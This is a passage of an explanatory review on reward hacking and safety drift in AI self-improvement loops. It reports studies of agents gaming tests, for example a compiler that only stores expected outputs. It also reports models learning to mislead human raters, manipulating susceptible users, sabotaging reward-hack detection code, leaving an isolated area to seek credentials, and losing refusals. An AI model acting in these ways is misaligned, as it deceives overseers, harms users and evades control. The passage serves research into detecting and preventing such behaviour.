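Skalse and colleagues showed that a useful unhackable proxy does exist for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) must not all lie on one line. A team choosing among ten saved versions of an agent has a finite list, but the theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists. The team would need to know how the versions rank on the true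 reward to recognise it.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. A reward for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though no dishwashing robot will find that policy in training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that the definition is too restrictive and that a good one should apply only to proxies that were reasonable to begin with. On that view, training on a reward unrelated to the goal is a mistake, not reward hacking. For a team running a self-improvement loop, it is more useful to know how far it can optimize a reasonable proxy before the true result starts to get worse.

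### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured reward hacking using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This model defined the true reward. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels. They then optimised a language model against the small reward models and checked the result with the large one.

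They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original. For best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, the true reward followed

true reward = d × (α − β × d)

where α sets the initial rate of gain and β sets how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so each n gives a definite d. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve runs as follows.

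| Answers to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Choosing from sixteen answers captures most of the available gain, and beyond about 147 each extra answer makes the choice slightly worse on average. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it with 60,000. The last row extends the curve well beyond the range they tested.

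For reinforcement learning the formula was

true reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

The two methods have different coefficients, and reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so a value of d that is safe for one may not be safe for the other. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true reward peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.72, falls to 0.83 at twice that distance and reaches zero at 7.39.

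For the true reward to peak and then fall, the reward model's errors must get worse as answers move away from those it learned from. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. Longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. Random error alone would not produce a peak. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better, and one that scores 4 above is 2 better. The true reward rises half as fast as the proxy, but it keeps rising.

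Several of their results might help a team decide how to respond. Larger reward models gave a higher peak in true reward, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A policy five times larger gained less from the training but peaked at nearly the same distance from the original model. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping training earlier. At any given distance from the original model, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the true reward unchanged. The researchers warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

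Their formula also suggests why a loop should collect fresh judgements. If a team takes the policy in the last example to a distance of 5.44 with one reward model, the true reward is 0.83. If the team retrains the reward model halfway and the coefficients stay the same, each half adds 1.36, for a total of 2.72. Gao and colleagues derived this benefit from the formula but did not test it. They also note that their simulation leaves out human raters' mistakes. Their large reward model was right by definition, but human raters can prefer an answer that merely looks good, and retraining on their judgements would repeat that mistake.

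### What later work has changed

The same curve appears when there is no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

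Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the number of human comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the true quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the gain over the original policy satisfies

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

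where K is the KL divergence the team allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01, then 10,000 comparisons limit the gain to 3.3σ, and allowing a KL divergence above 5.3 cannot raise that limit. A million comparisons raise it to 4.5σ, with a useful KL of up to 9.9. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by little more than a third.

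Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model trained, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak reward, while a straight line in M explained 57.1 per cent. A curve in ln M did almost as well (99.0 per cent), so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The pattern held when noise reversed a third of the labels. However, as in the 2022 study, a model supplied all the labels. The researchers also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

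In a self-improvement loop, the amount of human data behind the reward should determine how far the model is allowed to move from its starting point. A team that doubles its training steps each month but collects no new human comparisons should expect the intended result to peak and then get worse at some point, and it won't be able to detect the decline from the proxy score.

### Code agents that improve only the proxy

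Coding loops usually run the code and keep whatever scores best, rather than use a learned reward model. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, tested whether this is safer by giving agents a low-compute public score to improve and checking their final code with a more realistic private one.

In Kernel-Bench, agents rewrote 43 GPU kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor. The public score was the kernel's speed in isolation, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. In ALE-Bench, agents wrote programs for ten scheduling, packing and similar problems. The public score used a limited set of cases, and the private score used the full set. Each agent ran on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex or Claude Opus 4.5 and had 100 steps to improve its code.

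The study counts a run as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private one did not. That happened in 73.8 per cent of runs on Kernel-Bench and 46.8 per cent on ALE-Bench. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that reprints the full study, gives the rates for each model. On Kernel-Bench without any countermeasure, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, at 84.0 per cent, and GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest, at 70.5 per cent. However, GPT-5.1-Codex had the largest average difference between its public and private gains.

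This count includes more than cheating. Suppose a kernel takes up 1 per cent of a model's training time and an agent honestly makes it twice as fast. Training time then falls by half a per cent, which ordinary variation in timing could hide, so the run might count as a hack. As with cheating, the developer gains almost nothing from the reported speed-up, but rewriting the agent's instructions about honesty would not fix the problem.

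On Kernel-Bench, reward hacking increased with the number of steps, from 26.4 per cent at step 10 to 57.8 per cent at step 100. The paper's text describes these figures as the share of tasks with a public gain minus the share with a private gain, which may be why the step-100 figure is lower than 73.8 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that early steps find most of the real improvements and later steps increasingly select code that exploits the public score. This pattern resembles the curves for reward models. But a run cannot count as a hack until its public score has risen, so part of the increase may come from agents whose public scores had not yet risen by step 10.

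### Asking the agent to check itself

The researchers also tried self-critique. At certain points, the model reviewed its past edits and scores and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it judged that it was, later prompts included the warning. The table gives the share of runs with a public gain but no private gain, averaged over the three models.

| When the agent reviewed its work | Kernel-Bench | ALE-Bench |
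|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After each step, with a 10% chance | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After each step, with a 15% chance | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After each step, with a 20% chance | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Self-critique helped on Kernel-Bench with a 15 per cent chance of review but not with a 20 per cent chance, though a reliable method should help about equally at both. The schedule that did best on Kernel-Bench did worst on ALE-Bench. The ALE-Bench results come from ten problems and three attempts per model, so a few unusual problems could shift the averages considerably. A team could not choose a schedule from these results and expect it to work on its own tasks.

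The review also did not change the selection rule. Even when an agent recognised a hack, an honest version could survive only if it beat the agent's best public score, so the score could still favour the hack despite the warning.

### SpecBench: visible tests and hidden tests

SpecBench applies the same idea to much larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests combine those features in ways the specification requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test might use all three in one query.

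The gap is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but their hidden pass rates varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had an average gap of 43 to 48 percentage points under three different search methods. Stronger models generally had smaller gaps, but none reached zero.

The worst gaps grew with program length. For each tenfold increase in lines of code, the 90th-percentile gap (the level that only one run in ten exceeded) rose by about 27 points. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so a long program is a weak warning sign for any single run.

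One run on the C compiler task matches the formal definition exactly. An early version was a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. A later version only stored the expected results of the visible tests, and it passed 97 per cent of those and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected on visible tests alone, so it kept the later version and discarded the useful earlier one.

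Deliberate exploits of this kind were rare. More often, the agent built each feature separately, without a shared structure. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call this reward hacking too, but a hurried programmer could write the same code in good faith, and weaker models' larger gaps between visible and hidden test scores may partly reflect a lack of skill. The gap is better understood as a measure of how much the visible tests overstate the program's quality.

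Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but more thorough visible tests on the compiler task widened it by 25 points. Close human supervision helped only with what the supervisors thought to test. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler under continuous human guidance, using a standard suite of more than 900 programs. The compiler passed 97.8 per cent of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones. Nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which the standard suite did not include.

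### Does more training make it worse?

In these coding experiments, the models' weights stayed fixed and the exploitation came from search. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied models before and after reinforcement learning. They turned small grid games into text. In some games, the agent sees one reward while the researchers record a hidden score for the behaviour they want.

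GPT-5-mini hacked the reward without any training on these games. In a boat race that rewards the agent for stepping on arrows, it moved back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward repeatedly, much like the CoastRunners boat. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. The prompts did not state the goal, so some failures could have been misunderstandings. When the researchers told a related Qwen model without extended reasoning to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, less than half of what the Thinking model scored without being told the goal.

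A good hidden score could also be misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well in a game that tests whether an agent accepts being switched off, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off-switch for an object to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward, and the gap between visible and hidden scores widened. The models were already competent enough to find a rewarding routine early, so they settled into it before trying the safer alternative. Prompts or settings that encouraged exploration did not change this.

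However, reward hacking became less common in one experiment on agents that improve other agents. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a system repeatedly rewrote a research agent's scaffold and selected versions by a numerical grade. The researchers tested successive agents on 38 GPU-kernel problems that didn't count toward the grade, using Zhao and colleagues' comparison of isolated and realistic speed. The share of problems on which the agents hacked fell from version to version, although the selection process didn't reward honesty. The experiment doesn't identify which rewrites caused the drop.

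The difference may lie in what each loop selected. The kernel study kept the best-scoring code for a single task, so an exploit carries over to the next step. The research-agent loop kept scaffolds that did well on a separate set of problems, where a trick tied to one test would help little. If this explanation is right, selecting for performance across varied tasks should reduce narrow exploits, but it would not remove a flaw that all the tasks share.

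### Rubrics and criteria that stop mattering

Many tasks have no test suite, so developers write a rubric, a list of criteria that a judging model checks one by one. The reward is the number of criteria an answer meets, usually weighted by importance. A rubric is easier to inspect than a single score from a reward model, but adding the criteria together gives the model being trained a way to hack the reward.

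Suppose a rubric for code changes has ten criteria worth 0.1 each. The agent always meets seven of them and never meets "handles every date correctly". GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, and they all score the same on these eight criteria, so only the other two affect training, "explains the change" and "reports that the tests passed". An agent can satisfy a careless judge on the last one by writing that the tests passed, whether or not it ran them. The total score rises from 0.7 to 0.9 while the code still puts a December invoice in the wrong month.

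The first half of this example has some support in practice. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) cites work by Tyagi and colleagues in which a substantial share of rubric criteria were already always met or never met by current models. A team should therefore track each criterion separately and have experts check those whose pass rates are rising. For criteria such as running the tests, the judge should check the log of what the agent did and ignore the agent's own account.

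### When a better agent makes the audit worse

Teams that use several checks also need to know whether each one still works. Cieślak and Łubiński describe how a common way to test this stops working as the agent improves.

Suppose an answer succeeds only if it has the right format and the right content. One verifier checks format. The team audits it on the agent's latest answers by calculating its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect verifier might seem bound to score 1, but some failures have the right format and the wrong content, and the format verifier cannot tell these from successes. If q is the share of failures with the right format, then

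AUC = (1 − q) × (AUC against format failures) + q × (AUC against content failures)

A perfect format verifier scores (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.5, or 1 − q/2, where q is the share of failures with the right format. When only 16 per cent of failures have the right format, it scores 0.92. Once the agent has mastered the format and 96 per cent of failures have it, the same verifier scores 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

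This happened on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After training, the model got more than twice as many answers right, and the format verifier's AUC fell from 0.919 to 0.506. But the verifier's performance barely changed when measured directly against badly formatted answers.

A team that sees such a fall may replace or retrain a verifier that works. A worse verifier can also score higher in the audit. Suppose verifier A is 0.10 better than B at catching format failures, but B is 0.15 better at catching content failures because it happens to pick up some clues about content. B scores higher in the audit whenever q is above 0.10/(0.10 + 0.15) = 0.4. In a test on online comments labelled for emotion, the target was comments that expressed neither annoyance nor gratitude. A verifier for annoyance had an AUC of 0.679 when measured directly and 0.442 in the audit. Mixing in a score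 for gratitude lowered the direct AUC to 0.570 and raised the audit AUC to 0.681.

Retraining on the agent's latest answers can then do lasting harm, because those answers contain hardly any format failures. In an experiment with heart recordings, verifiers retrained after such an audit performed worse on other data, and more of the outputs they helped select broke the constraints.

The problem arises only when a team judges a partial check against overall success. Cieślak and Łubiński do not claim that any particular company runs this exact loop, although its parts are in common use. They propose keeping a set of old failures of each kind, testing each verifier on the kind it is meant to catch, and including those failures every time the verifier is retrained.

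### When the human evaluator is the flaw

A model can also exploit the person who scores it. In 2017, the robot hand did this by chance when it only appeared to grasp an object. In 2024, two groups tested whether ordinary training on human approval teaches language models to do this more generally.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested models on questions about long passages and on programming problems. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, and the researchers compared their judgments with the true answers. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programming problems.

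Nobody had asked the models to deceive. If people kept rejecting the same share of correct answers, a 24-point rise in false acceptances would lower J, the measure of signal quality from earlier, by 0.24. A team that measured its raters' accuracy only before training would have missed this drop. The time limit probably made the effect larger than it would be for an expert with hours to spend, but most paid annotators and busy developers work under similar limits.

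In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly.

A hypothetical example shows why training leads a model to manipulate only susceptible users. Suppose they make up 2 per cent of users, and manipulation raises their ratings by 1 point but lowers everyone else's by 0.5. Manipulating everyone changes the average rating by 0.02 − 0.49 = −0.47, so training discourages it. Manipulating only the susceptible users raises the average by 0.02, so training rewards the model for using any clue in the conversation that identifies them. An auditor who reads 100 random conversations has a 13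 per cent chance of seeing no susceptible user. Filtering the training data with a judging model helped in some of the experiments but led to subtler manipulation in others.

The users in that study were language models, so it could not show how people would respond. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a later, real case in which users approved of responses that were not in their interests, although OpenAI did not report that the model singled out susceptible people. A team that trains on user feedback should therefore test new versions on simulated or volunteer users who are lonely, distressed or easily persuaded, and report those results separately from the average.

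### When hacking spreads to other misconduct

A coding agent that learns to fake test results is a nuisance. It would be much more serious if this also made the agent more willing to deceive or sabotage in unrelated work.

Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, describes a model whose cheating on coding tasks spread to other kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers first gave the model information about ways to cheat, either in extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, chosen because they could be hacked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and behave well only for appearances. When asked to work on code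 for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken that code 12 per cent of the time.

Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but the model still misbehaved in agentic tasks. A self-improvement loop that tested models only in chat would have accepted it.

Describing the hack differently during training worked much better. When the researchers stated in the training prompt that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting, the model still learned to exploit them, but the other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The researchers' explanation is that pre-training text links cheating with other bad conduct, so rewarding what the model has learned to classify as cheating strengthens all of these behaviours, unless the model has permission, in which case the reward strengthens only the permitted behaviour. The code still passes tests without solving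 the problem, so developers also have to close the loophole.

In an August 2026 study, Anthropic again trained a model in coding environments with known loopholes. According to Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, the model learned to exploit them and then behaved worse in simulated cybersecurity tests, where it left an isolated area and tried to obtain credentials. The researchers had built these conditions to provoke the behaviour. In both studies the loopholes stayed open throughout training, and in the 2025 study the model also received hints about how to cheat. A company that patches loopholes as it finds them would give a model less practice at exploiting them, and the experiments don't show how much practice it takes to produce the worse behaviour.

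One result suggests that a little cheating in the fine-tuning data may be enough to start reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues cite *Countdown-Code*, by Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in which cheating in 1 per cent of the fine-tuning examples led to severe hacking in later reinforcement learning. A self-improvement loop that fine-tunes on its own accepted answers can easily exceed that share. With the judge from the filtering example, 10 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong even when the agent is right half the time. If a tenth of those wrong answers pass by exploiting the judge, cheating makes up 1 per cent of the fine-tuning examples in the first round.

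## Losing safe behaviour or the original goal without reward hacking

A self-improvement loop can drift even if the system earns every reward legitimately. The coding agent at the start, for example, gradually stopped warning developers before it deleted files. Training raises the reward by adjusting weights that many behaviours share, so it can also change behaviours that don't affect the score. Training corrects a behaviour that gets worse only if that behaviour affects the score.

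Each round starts from the model that the previous round changed. How much a KL penalty helps depends on its reference model. If the reference is always the previous version, the penalty limits the size of each step, but the total distance from the original model can keep growing.

### How small losses add up

Suppose an agent refuses all 1,000 harmful requests in a test, and each round of training loses 1 per cent of the remaining refusals. The agent refuses 990 requests after one round, 980 after two and 818 after 20. A check that allows up to 2 per cent fewer refusals than the previous version would pass all 20 versions. If the check compared each version with the original agent instead, it would stop the loop at the third round, when the agent refuses 970. At Cursor's fastest pace of one release every five hours, 20 rounds would take about four days.

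In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained three small models for 500 steps with two self-training methods, including Absolute Zero, in which a model sets its own programming tasks. The models refused 96 to 99 per cent of harmful requests at the start, but only about 70 to 75 per cent by the end. Most of the loss came in the first 200 steps, so a constant rate fitted to the whole run would underestimate the early damage.

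### Four routes to misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended and harmful behaviour. They tested four parts of an agent that a loop can change: its weights, memory, tools and workflow (the arrangement of steps and model calls). The last column of the table shows the effect of simple repairs, discussed later in this section.

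| What the loop changed | Measure | Before | After | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (7-billion-parameter model) | Safe answers to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | Unsafe runs when reusing its own tools | Not measured | 65.5% | Not tested |
| Workflow | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

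To study changes to a model's weights, the researchers compared four published Absolute Zero models with the Qwen2.5 models they came from. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points in all four pairs. The smaller of two coding models improved from 54.0 to 72.6 per cent on MATH-500, so the training worked as intended. But after training, that model refused only one of 160 requests for malicious code, down from 50 before.

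The memory experiment did not change the model's weights. A coding agent worked on real software issues for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. With those notes in its prompt, its refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points. The share of requests on which it produced the harmful result rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, so more than half of the requests it stopped refusing did not end in a successful attack.

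Shao and colleagues also gave seven models hand-written records in which a shortcut, such as an unnecessary refund, had earned high ratings. In one run, GPT-5 acted against the user's or the company's interests in 14 of 40 cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 39. Without the records, no model did. This behaviour is closer to reward hacking, since the agents copied whatever had raised the rating. In a simulation of 100 rounds, a customer-service agent behaved well until about round 50, earned a high rating for one unjustified refund, and was much less safe by round 60. Even a round-by-round tolerance would probably catch a change that sudden.

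The tool experiment had 25 cases, each with two tasks. The agent first wrote a tool for a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive, and then got a similar job in which a weakness in the tool could do damage. On average, the eight models tested behaved unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases. The experiment had no comparison without self-made tools, so it shows that unsafe behaviour was common but not that self-improvement increased it.

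The workflow experiment used AFlow, a program that searches for better arrangements of model calls. After 20 rounds on coding problems, the best arrangement asked the model for three separate answers and then chose among them. Accuracy rose from 81.6 to 93.3 per cent, and refusals fell to 5.6 per cent. The choice among three answers may explain the drop in refusals. If each answer has a 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, and the last step always prefers an answer that isn't one, the system refuses only when all three answers do, which is 4.8 per cent of the time (0.363³). This calculation treats the answers as independent, which answers to the same request are not, so its close match with the observed rate is partly luck. Still, adding a step that looks harmless can remove most refusals without any change to the model.

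### Harmless examples can weaken refusals

The self-generated data in the Absolute Zero experiment contained ordinary coding tasks and nothing harmful. To test whether reinforcement learning had caused the loss of safe behaviour, Shao and colleagues fine-tuned the original coding model directly on the correct solutions. Its share of safe answers on HarmBench fell from 70.5 to 52.25 per cent, whereas reinforcement learning had lowered it only to 63.5 per cent. So a model can lose safe behaviour without harmful examples or a flawed reward. This probably happened because the training examples only showed the model carrying out requests, never declining them.

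*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in agents that only kept notes. Seven models stored experience from harmless web and household tasks, and all seven then complied with harmful requests more often on each of three benchmarks. On BrowserART, a test of web agents, GPT-4o's compliance rate rose from 37 to 51 per cent when it collected notes as it worked. The rate was only 38 per cent when extra instructions of the same length replaced the notes, so the increase came from the content of the notes rather than the length of the prompt.

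The researchers then read cases in which the notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the notes supplied a procedure for getting things done. In a minority, the notes only fixed the agent's output format, which let it complete a harmful task it had previously failed. The share of these format cases reached 39 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the household tasks. A rise in successful attacks can therefore reflect more skill as well as less caution, so a team should count refusals separately.

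### Separating self-modification from chance

A single failure after self-improvement is weak evidence that self-improvement caused it, because an agent can behave differently on two runs of the same task. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tries to trace failures to particular changes the agent made to itself. The agent is a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. While doing five ordinary tasks, it can rewrite its standing instructions, memory or tools. It receives feedback on whether it completed each task but never on safety. The researchers then switch off self-modification and give five safety tests to both this agent and a copy that has never modified itself.

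A failure counts only if the unmodified copy passes the test and a judging model traces the failure to something the agent stored earlier. Across 48 task sequences and three models, the self-modifying agents failed 316 of 720 tests, while the unmodified copies failed none. The self-modifying agents also completed more of the tasks, 47.2 per cent compared with 35.7 per cent.

The zero does not measure how safe the unmodified agents were, because the researchers had searched for tests that those agents would pass. Such a search can also make random failures look like an effect of the modification. Suppose each copy fails a test 30 per cent of the time, at random. In 21 per cent of paired runs, the modified copy fails and the unmodified copy passes. A search that tries six wordings of the test has a 76 per cent chance of finding at least one such pair. The judge guards against this by looking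 for a stored cause, but a judge can find a plausible cause for a random failure.

Across every wording that the search tried, self-modifying agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent) and unmodified agents failed 833 (24 per cent). Only the modified agent failed in 514 attempts, and only the unmodified one in 242. Chance alone would rarely produce so large an imbalance, although the wordings are revisions of the same tasks and so are not fully independent. The 8-point difference is a better guide than 44 per cent against zero, but it may still overstate the difference in ordinary use, because the search was looking for tests that the modified agents would fail.

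Changes to tools led to failures in 56 per cent of tests, compared with 39 per cent for standing instructions and 37 per cent for memory. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only when asked to. Another, while handling insurance paperwork, gave itself a permanent instruction to include full identifiers in such documents. When the user later wanted to tell a friend she might be late for dinner, the agent put her bank account number in the message. The request had asked for banking details, so some people would say the agent was following instructions. In both cases, a rule that was useful for one job became the default for others.

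Das and colleagues also trained a monitor to read the agent's written reasoning. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 per cent of failures that came from instructions or memory but only 55 per cent of those from tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool.

### Losing variety

When a loop trains each version on the previous version's outputs, anything missing from those outputs is also missing from the training data. Suppose 1 per cent of a coding agent's correct fixes use an unusual approach, and each new version learns from 100 correct fixes picked at random. The chance that none of the 100 uses that approach is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the next version copies the examples exactly, the approach is permanently lost, even though nothing in the loop was biased against it.

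With n examples per round, the chance that two random answers use different approaches is multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/n each round. With 100 examples, it falls by 1 per cent a round, so 82 per cent of the original variety is left after 20 rounds, the same figure as in the refusal example. Researchers call the extreme form of this process model collapse.

Selection by score can narrow the outputs much faster, as in the earlier simplified account of self-rewarding models. This narrowing may explain why, in the coding experiments with rejection-only training, the GRPO-trained model solved fewer problems than the rejection-only model when both had many attempts.

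Larger samples help. With 1,000 examples per round, the chance of losing the unusual approach in one round is about 0.004 per cent. Mixing in the original human examples also helps, because any approach they contain stays in the training data. Variety can also fall because the model has stopped trying bad approaches, which is an improvement. A team can tell the difference by counting the distinct correct solutions each version finds.

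### Judges that favour their own style

If the judge is the same model as the agent, or a close relative, it may prefer answers written the way it would write them. A small preference is enough to take over a loop. Suppose half of an agent's answers are in the judge's style, and the two styles are equally good. The judge compares random pairs and chooses its own style 60 per cent of the time when the styles differ. If s is the share of answers in that style, its share among the winners is

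s × (1 + 0.2 × (1 − s))

which is 55 per cent when s is 50. If each version copies the previous round's winners, the share reaches 60 per cent after two rounds and 89 after ten.

This case borders on reward hacking, because the style raises the score without making the answers more useful. But an expert reading the highest-scoring outputs, as suggested at the start, would find nothing wrong, since each answer is as good as before. The problem is that the alternatives have disappeared. If the judge also learns from the winning answers, its preference for the style may strengthen too.

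A judge is not always lenient towards agents built on a model from its own family. Das and colleagues used Kimi K2.5 as the safety judge for all three models, and it found the highest failure rate, 61 per cent, in the agents that ran on Kimi K2.5 itself. That doesn't rule out bias, because the judge may still have missed some of those agents' failures. Researchers could test for bias directly by having a second model rewrite all the answers in one neutral style and checking whether the judge's choices change.

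### When people change their criteria

People's standards also change as they read more outputs. A developer may at first approve any edit that works. After a hundred edits, she notices that the agent often reformats lines she never asked it to touch, and she starts rejecting those edits. Her approval rate falls even though the agent hasn't changed. In the AutoLibra experiment, too, people's comments kept adding new metrics as the agent improved.

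The approval rate can look the same whether the standard has changed or the outputs have departed from it. To tell which happened, a team can save a sample of outputs from each version and score them all under both the old and new criteria. The figures in this invented example are approval rates.

| | Old criteria | New criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 80% | 65% |
| Version 10 | 82% | 74% |

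Version 10 is better than version 1 under both the old and the new criteria, but the recorded approval rate fell from 80 to 74 per cent because people judged version 1 by the old criteria and version 10 by the new ones. Approval can also rise while an agent gets worse by the developers' original standard. For example, developers who get used to an agent that deletes files without warning may stop marking it down.

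The table doesn't show which standard is right. A stricter rule that developers adopted after seeing a real problem is probably an improvement, but a looser one that they adopted out of habit may not be. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that changes to behavioural requirements need authorisation and a check of their effects. It also warns that when a system can revise its own evaluation criteria, a higher score may only mean that the measure has changed. With a dated, written record of each change, a team can at least tell which standard an old score was based on.

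### How much repairs restore

Unmeasured behaviour can improve or get worse. In RSI Arena, one model became much more willing to help with harmful requests, while three others became safer. When a model starts refusing fewer harmful requests, several methods can restore some of the lost refusals.

Shao and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model a short round of safety training after its self-training, using DPO on 1,000 pairs of answers. This recovered 3.25 of the 4.5 percentage points it had lost in its rate of safe answers, or 72 per cent. That is only 13 more safe answers on a 400-request test, so the true share recovered is uncertain. They also gave the agent with notes an instruction to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, which recovered 28 per cent of the lost refusals without lowering its score on 50 coding tasks. A similar instruction in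 the workflow recovered 24 per cent. None of the three repairs restored the original level, but all were simple first attempts.

Preventing the loss may work better. Liu and colleagues identified a set of internal features, under 2 per cent of the total, that made their models more likely to refuse. Switching these off in a Llama model cut its refusals from 96 to 49 per cent. When they repeated the self-training with a penalty on changes to those features, refusals stayed above 95 per cent and task scores rose about as much as without it. The result held for a larger model and for runs of up to 5,000 steps.

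As a side effect, the models refused up to 18 per cent of harmless requests. The paper also gives the strength of the penalty inconsistently, as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, and reports refusals of only about 90 per cent at 0.5. Other groups need to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result. Zhao and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they added memories of refusing harmful tasks. Their agents did less harm but also failed at more harmless tasks.

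A repair may not last if the loop continues. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), another survey, notes that most defences assume a single round of fine-tuning, but a loop keeps applying the pressure that caused the damage. Removing the cause may not be enough either. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which deliberately contaminated tasks led a hyperagents system to write itself an instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and still wrote insecure code after more rounds on clean tasks.

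How often a team repairs the system can matter as much as how well each repair works. Suppose refusals fall by 1 per cent a round, as before, and each repair recovers 72 per cent of the total loss so far. With a repair every 20 rounds, refusals eventually move between about 76 and 93 per cent of their original level. With a repair after every round, they stay above 98 per cent. These figures assume that every repair works equally well, which the experiments have not tested. Pu and colleagues note that another survey found little evidence on whether repairs carry over to later versions.

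## Checking each new version and deciding when to stop

Repairs can wear off and small losses can add up, so a team needs to check every new version before it replaces the old one. The team should choose the checks before it sees any results, because a developer who has just watched the proxy reward rise will easily find reasons to excuse a drop in another measure.

### The procedure

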